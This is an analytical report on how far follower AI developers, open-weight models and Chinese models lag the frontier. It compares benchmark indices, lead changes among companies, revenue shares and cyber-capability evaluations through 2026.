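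A follower without Meta's money could not have made the same offers. Some researchers leave for companies with less compute, such as those who went from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but many move the other way, especially from universities to large companies. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore spreads knowledge mainly among companies that can afford it.

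Followers can learn from a leader's published research, and even from hints about what it is working on. Before o1 appeared, OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding each step of a model's solution and hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that plan ahead. Cloutier and colleagues consider both signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing related work. Google DeepMind published the full AlphaFold 2 method on the same day that the paper on RoseTTAFold, a rival system, came out, so secrecy would have gained it little.

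Followers gain more from open weights than from a paper. A follower can start from someone else's finished model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen, instead of paying for its own pretraining. It can also train on the outputs of an open model that it runs on its own computers, where no provider can cut off its access. Leaders can do the same with their followers' models, but they gain less because their own are usually better.

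### Why Chinese developers are closing some models

Developers have changed their minds about open weights in both directions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but Meta later planned to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Baidu, a Chinese search company, favoured closed models until R1's success, which it cited as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

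One reason for developers to close their models is that other companies can make money from open ones. American hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together AI sell access to open-weight Chinese models and keep much of the revenue. Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. *The Warring States Period* cites the revenue kept by hosting companies as part of the reason Chinese developers' revenue has grown more slowly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and expects the Chinese developers to start closing their models.

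Many Western customers would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so a Chinese developer that stopped publishing its models' weights would have to rely more on customers at home and in countries without access to American AI. It could instead keep publishing the weights under a licence that requires hosting companies to pay.

Safety is another reason to delay releasing a model's weights. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it said rivalled Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at cyber defence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

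Developers' decisions about whether to release their model weights affect how fast knowledge spreads. If Chinese developers keep their best models closed, the best open-weight model will fall further behind the frontier even if the developers do not, and smaller followers will have less to build on.

### Whether a tenfold gap can close

Epoch AI judges that these routes probably make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but don't close it. Without them, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of about 11 months. The lag would fall to six months if the follower's compute went three times as far, and to two and a half months if it went six times as far. The lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026, four months, is within that range.

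The best evidence against this judgment comes from newer models. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
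| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The time followers take to catch up roughly halves with each era. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks within eleven weeks of Fable's release. If those scores reflect general ability, Moonshot passed Anthropic's best public model despite having far less compute.

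There are good reasons to doubt that. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, and they warn that developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which could raise its scores more than its general ability. K3 may also have used more compute than the tenfold gap implies, since KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to its development.

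The halving could also come from faster progress across the whole industry, which shortens the time to reach a fixed target even if the capability gap stays the same.

GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Zhipu released on 23 November 2026, is harder to explain with Epoch AI's argument. Zhipu says a new design makes it as good as models with two to three trillion parameters, about three to four times its size. If that holds across many kinds of work, a follower has found a large efficiency gain of its own just as distillation was getting harder.

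Moonshot's expectations fit Epoch AI's view better. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips. This suggests that Moonshot doesn't expect better methods to fully make up for the missing chips.

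## The measured gap among the leading companies

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the customers. By the time they revised the paper 14 months later as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the technical lead was gone. Sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and each of the top four had released or updated its best model in the previous three months.

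Their ranking came from Arena, a website then known as LMSYS, where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. A model rated Δ points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model was rated 37 points above Google's and 54 points above Anthropic's, so people should have preferred it to Google's only 55% of the time and to Anthropic's only 58% of the time. It was rated 154 points above the original GPT-4, so people should have preferred it to that model 71% of the time.

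The ratings of the leading companies' models have converged since early 2023. OpenAI's best model was then rated 205 points above Google's, enough to win 76% of comparisons, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the first would beat the fourth 53% of the time.

Arena probably exaggerates this convergence. Like the preference test in Sernau's memo, it depends on what people happen to ask, and many requests are too easy to show which of two good models is better. In March 2026, OpenAI ranked fourth on Arena but first on the ECI, where it was 3.6 points above Anthropic and 6.5 above xAI. The gap with xAI equals about five months of progress. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating partly reflects how well a developer has adapted to the platform.

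### Two companies close together, the rest further back

The ECI covers a longer period and is a more demanding measure. The table below compares each company's best model with the leader's in mid-August of each year, using scores Epoch AI published for models released up to August 2026.

| ECI points behind the leader | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | leader | 1.0 | leader | 0.8 |
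| Anthropic | 5.1 | leader | 5.6 | leader |
| Google | 11.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| xAI | no score | no score | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | no score | 2.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

In August 2024, five companies were within three points of each other. Since then, the gap between first and second place has stayed small, at 3.1 points in 2025 and 0.8 in 2026. But the gap between first and third has grown from 1.0 point in 2024 to 4.2 in 2025 and 5.4 in 2026. By August 2026, the data therefore supported both the view that leads in AI don't last, based on the top two alone, and the view that the top two are pulling away from the others.

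The spread since 2024 is too large to be measurement error, at least for Mistral, but the change from 4.2 to 5.4 could be, because each score is uncertain by two or three points. Comparing companies on a single date can also mislead, since a company looks worst just before a release and best just after.

Converting the scores to months makes this effect easy to see. Each score corresponds to a date on the trend line for the frontier's progress since April 2024. A company falls one month further behind every month until it releases something better. This method gives the following ranges for the period up to February 2026.

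| Company | Smallest lag behind the trend | Largest lag behind the trend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
| Google | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| xAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
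| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Anthropic's largest and smallest lags came in the same month, when the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its lag from seven months to one. A lag of six or seven months for any of the top three therefore means little unless it lasts. Mistral's and Meta's largest lags, however, were also their most recent.

Followers now match OpenAI's models much sooner than they used to. Google took 14 months to reach GPT-4's score but only three months to reach GPT-5's. Anthropic's time fell from 12 months to six, and Meta's from 16 to eight. Anthropic had nearly matched GPT-5 earlier, when Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.05 points of it after three and a half months. Faster progress at the frontier explains part of this, but the pace only about doubled, which is not enough to account for Google's drop from 14 months to three.

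### How often first place changes hands

GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days. The Decoder concluded in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that competition has become much fiercer.

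That conclusion needs some adjusting, because the new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. In 8 of the 17 lead changes in Epoch AI's later table, one OpenAI model replaced another. Counting companies instead of models gives fewer and longer spells in the lead.

| Company in first place | From | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 6 weeks |
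| OpenAI | April 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 28 weeks |
| Google | March 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | at least 9 weeks |

First place passed from one company to another nine times in a little over three years, or 2.8 times a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* predicts two or three changes a year for two equal developers when releases are expensive. But two equal developers would each lead half the time, and OpenAI led 86% of the time. Even after GPT-4 lost its lead, OpenAI led 80% of the time until June 2026.

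OpenAI usually regained first place quickly. It did so 40 days after Claude 3 Opus and about three weeks after each of the two Google models that had taken the lead. Korinek and Vipra had noticed the same pattern on Arena. OpenAI may have had a better model nearly ready each time, so a rival's few weeks in first place may not mean that the rival had caught up with OpenAI's research.

Many of these changes are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several periods in the lead would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5 in the data behind its count, so even the most recent change of leader depends on which edition of the index one uses.

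Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, breaking October's tie between Anthropic and OpenAI. Extending Epoch AI's trend since the first reasoning models, 14 points a year, gives a top score of 168 for November. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the trend's 90% range for the next record, which ran from about 164 to 174.

### Meta, Mistral and xAI

Meta's position has changed more than anyone's. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 was within about a point of the best model. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was almost 12 points behind. Critics accused Meta of tuning variants for leaderboards and perhaps training on test questions, which the company disputed. By March 2026, Meta's best Arena rating was 168 points below Anthropic's, so people would have preferred Meta's answers to Anthropic's only 28% of the time.

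Meta began to close its gap with the frontier in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. Its best scored model just before the release was 25 points behind the frontier, and Muse Spark was six points behind. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) blamed Meta's lag on dysfunction and changes of leadership, and said there was no obvious reason to believe that the company would ever produce a leading general model. On 4 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all developers.

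Mistral has had no such recovery. Its best model, from April 2026, scores 142.5 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Unlike Meta, Mistral has no advertising business to pay for a million H100s. But on Arena, people would prefer its answers to the leader's 38% of the time, so a lag of more than a year may matter little to someone who mostly asks everyday questions.

The two cases suggest that a long lag is not permanent for a company that can afford to start again, but they don't show that money is sufficient, and xAI gives good reason to doubt it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had reached Arena's top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it was only 0.6 ECI points behind the best model. A year later, Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind. According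 to Second Thoughts, key staff kept leaving and xAI could not make use of its first giant data centre, so it handed the site over to Anthropic.

xAI's decline is less clear on other measures. On an older version of its index, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on 1 September, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 is five points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about four months.

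### Google's return

Second Thoughts argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep trading the lead while everyone else found it very hard to catch up. It attributed this to early success bringing investment, customers and talented staff, which bring more success, rather than to AI speeding up research. In this account, Google's failure was surprising because it had plenty of chips, data and researchers. Fewer than 1% of programmers in an informal survey preferred Gemini, though the respondents may have favoured Anthropic. Engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude.

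The scores up to August fit this account. Between February and August 2026, Google's best ECI score rose by 2.5 points, while the frontier rose by more than six. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers, behind two Chinese companies. But every model that raised Google's best ECI score in those months came from Flash, Google's smaller and cheaper series. Google had not released a new flagship since February.

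On 28 October, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic and OpenAI soon moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which left Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, in third place on 18 November. Google had gone from seventh to first in eight weeks, so its weak position in the summer reflected its release schedule more than a compounding lead for the other two. It is still unclear whether xAI and Meta will fall back or catch up as Google did.

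The ranking of the top two can change even faster. GPT-6 Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Artificial Analysis updated its index on 4 September. Five days later, it scored both models at 53 points, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task as Fable.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, is the strongest candidate for a recent model that jumped far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic said it was much better than earlier models at finding flaws in software and at turning known flaws into working attacks.

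Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a separate version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead of the trend (range, 1 to 5 months).

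Anthropic was seven months ahead of the trend, but GPT-5.5 was ahead of it too, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was closer to three and a half months of progress. Some people saw no lead because they had results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, or because they relied on tests that both models nearly aced. The lead became visible when testers ran the released version on newer, harder benchmarks. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, also called the model a step up, but in a field that was already improving fast.

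The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that earlier AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage was judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms overall.

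OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, three months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts both models far above the earlier trend. Sol and Mythos 5, Anthropic's improved version, could each consistently take over a simulated company network, which would take human experts several days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Only about 65% of the flaws in ExploitGym allow the kind of attack being tested, so Astra succeeded on roughly two thirds of those it could have exploited.

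Anthropic's lead in exploiting flaws therefore lasted about three months, not much longer than companies have typically stayed at the top of the ECI since GPT-4. The lead also didn't extend to general ability. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports an estimate by Ramez Naam that Mythos broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because it took Claude from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly above them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the estimate's significance. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, scored within a point of GPT-5.5 Pro, which fits Naam's reading.

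The ECI mostly covers public models, so it may show Anthropic's return to first place later than it happened. Anthropic had a model of Fable 5's class in April, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, but Anthropic did not regain the lead on the ECI until it released Fable 5 in June.

### Revenue and users

OpenAI's share of the market outlasted its technical lead. In November 2024, when the top models were close substitutes, Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than any other company. They attributed this to OpenAI having been first.

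The revenue lead has since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 30% in the third quarter of 2025 to 63% a year later. The 30% figure assumes that OpenAI's revenue that quarter equaled its quarterly average for 2025. Most of this shift happened while OpenAI had the top ECI score, so an overall lead in capability was not enough to protect OpenAI's revenue lead.

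Spending by businesses that connect models to their own software has become especially concentrated. Pejic puts Anthropic's share at 55%, close to double OpenAI's, and says the gap is widening. That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and leave out much of Google's business because Google sells AI as part of its office software and cloud services.

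On the standard index of concentration, shares of 55% and 28% alone give about 3,800, far above the 2,086 that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calculated for early 2026. The two sources cover different customers, so the difference is not a trend, and any claim that the market has become more or less concentrated needs to specify which market. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

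Consumers have been slower to switch than businesses. ChatGPT was the clear leader in 2023 and 2024, and in December 2026 Pejic still called it dominant, though with a lead that was "shrinking dramatically". Pejic expects Google to gain most because it can put Gemini in front of people through its search engine and phones, an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best model.

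## The measured gap to open-weight and Chinese models

Nearly all the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore almost the same as the gap between China and the United States. Estimates of this gap in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months.

### Epoch AI's estimates

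Open-weight models took 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against GPT-4's 126, which Epoch AI counts as a match because the difference is not statistically significant. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Open-weight models stayed level with the best closed models until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

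In October 2025, Epoch AI measured, for each level of capability, the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to match it. This lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap in points averaged 7, with an interval from 0 to 14. Because the lag is averaged over levels of capability, not over days, the long wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4 counts only for the few points just below GPT-4's score. The average also leaves out levels that open-weight models had not yet reached.

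In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the estimate with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Bogaart and colleagues described this as a slight widening since October. The evidence for that is weak because the rise from 3.5 to four months is well within the first estimate's interval, and the two methods average different things.

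### Why 8 points came out as four months

At the frontier's pace of 1.25 points a month, 8 points should take 6.4 months. The measured average lag is shorter, at four months, mostly because of how Epoch AI decides that one model has matched another. It recalculates the ECI many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Four months of progress is 5 points, so the rule in effect allows a deficit of about 3 points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months, so the frontier's uneven jumps explain little of the difference.

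On 28 May, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released in mid-November, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least six months behind. If K2.6 instead counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the best closed model until early February, the lag is less than four months. The shortest lag consistent with the scores is therefore roughly four months, but six months is the better single estimate.

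### The gap between China and the United States

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag is again the wait for a model to match GPT-4, this time a Chinese one. That wait affects this estimate more than the October estimate for open-weight models, because this one averages over days. Llama 3.1, which closed the gap for open-weight models in 2024, also doesn't count here because it is American.

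The seven-month figure uses data up to about the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year. According to Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release, and K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April, 8.4 months after GPT-5's.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI fits a statistical model much like the ECI's, but to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The US government is competing with China, which could bias CAISI's evaluation, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate of the gap is similar to the ECI's.

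The previous autumn, CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 from that August. Chinese developers released models often, but a new release did not necessarily bring them much closer to the frontier.

### Scores near the ceiling and head-to-head votes

Other measures put the US and China much closer together. Stanford's AI Index found near parity, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

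CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best American model in its comparison, show that a percentage like this depends heavily on which tests go into it.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Shortfall as a share of GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 9% |
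| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Both models answer nearly every question on the mathematics test correctly, so even a far better model could lead by only a few points. As scores on more tests near the maximum, the average percentage gap shrinks, even if the follower is still as many months behind. CAISI's combined scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

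Stanford's figures on convergence come from votes on Arena, which also don't separate good models well. Votes can reward something other than general ability. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after the model passed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding. Voters in that ranking compare web pages, so a model can do well by making attractive ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

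### Benchmarks from different eras

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure the whole history of language models with one set of benchmarks, because each is useful only for the models of its time. The most useful benchmarks in 2023 consisted of school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. By 2026 they consisted of long tasks in which an agent writes software or searches the web.

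In this account, the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did. At the start of the first era, Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on a scale where the era's best model scores 100. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek V3 was only 1.4 points behind GPT-4o. OpenAI had already opened a new gap with o1 by then, but the older tests could not measure it, so anyone using only those tests would have concluded that open-weight models had caught up.

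The ECI partly avoids this problem by linking old tests to new ones, but it assumes that one underlying ability explains all the scores. If working as an agent is a separate skill from solving mathematics problems, a model built mainly for agent work will look worse on the ECI than it does to the programmers who use it.

Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times halved, but followers can catch up faster without reaching the frontier. Catch-up time measures how long followers take to match the first closed model of each era, and closed models keep improving in the meantime. When Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, the best publicly available closed model was already six ECI points above K2.6.

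### Tests that developers choose

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, so the disagreement does not come from CAISI running the model badly. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including the two that are not public, which developers cannot easily train for.

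The selection of tests matters even if every score is accurate. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tests covered images or agent work and none covered cybersecurity or very long texts. The results are evidence that K3 was close to the best closed models at coding, but not that it was better overall.

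The lag also varies among skills that developers have less reason to target. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of whether a model can follow furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Claude Fable 5. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind those two. scaling01 used the index to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The lower figure counts from the release of the closed model just above K3, and the higher figure from that of the model just below it.

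The same calculation gives 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. K3 is strongest at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI figure uses a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from K3's first results. The score's 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. By the same method, K2.6 was 5.0 to 8.4 months behind when it came out in April. K3 may well have been closer to the frontier than K2.6, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure.

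K3 was much further behind at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tests with known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such work. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect ability rather than willingness to help.

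Comparisons of hacking ability will be harder to interpret from now on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its next model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. A low score for that model may therefore reflect Moonshot's caution as much as any lag in ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that day that Artificial Analysis had given the model 55 points on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken.

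Newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook K3.1 Pro. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Six weeks earlier, it had been 3 points behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days using another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. K3.1 Pro scored 337, matching Claude Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September. Counted from that date, K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when customers could first use it, 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 on 3 December. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

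There is less evidence about Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu's claim about the model's skill at cyber defence is weak evidence of its general ability. Cloutier and colleagues judged both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks driving Anthropic's growth. That makes GLM-5.3 a serious competitor for some customers, but doesn't establish how many months behind it is.

### Cost and unreleased models

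All these estimates compare the best models regardless of cost. For a customer with a limited budget, the lag can disappear. CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was close to DeepSeek V4 Pro in both price and ability. V4 Pro scored slightly higher overall and cost less on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The price advantage of Chinese models may shrink as they improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparing prices per token can also understate the relative cost of a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer, and scaling01 considers K3 less token-efficient than American models.

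Unreleased models make the gap larger than public scores suggest. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was six ECI points behind the best publicly available closed model but more than nine behind Claude Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 estimates at 161.

Counting Mythos Preview lengthens the catch-up time but does not change K2.6's calendar lag, because older models had already passed K2.6's level. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and expected Chinese models to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is roughly twice Kimi K3's calendar lag.

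Release delays also hide part of the calendar lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and the delay for Claude Fable 5 was up to 114 days. Open-weight models therefore matched GPT-4 about 21 months after its training ended. Chinese developers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. In scaling01's view, more thorough safety testing in America could account for about a month of that difference.

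### Whether the gap is closing

The lag in months is shorter than in early 2024, when no open-weight model had yet matched GPT-4, but the capability gap has changed less. The table shows how far some leading Chinese open-weight models were behind the best publicly available closed model on the day they came out. The first four rows use Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, and the last uses scaling01's estimate.

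| Open-weight model | Date | Best closed model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | o3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.5 |

The frontier advanced about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a gap of 8.6 points was 13 months of progress. After that it advanced 15 points a year, so a gap of 6.1 points was less than five months. About two thirds of the fall in months comes from the frontier's faster pace and a third from the smaller gap. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the differences among the last four rows mean little, and even the drop since 2023 could be partly error.

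The gap doesn't steadily widen or narrow in Raschka's figures either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights were released in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the gap between open and closed models could double to about six months even if the gap between the two countries stayed the same.

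Several sources of error are as large as the changes in the measured gap since mid-2024. Epoch AI's rule for ties moves its estimate by two months, and its interval for the period up to October 2025 is four months wide. K3.1 Pro's lag grew by more than a month in six weeks only because Moonshot had not yet released anything better.

Forecasts from these trends depend on the index. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.
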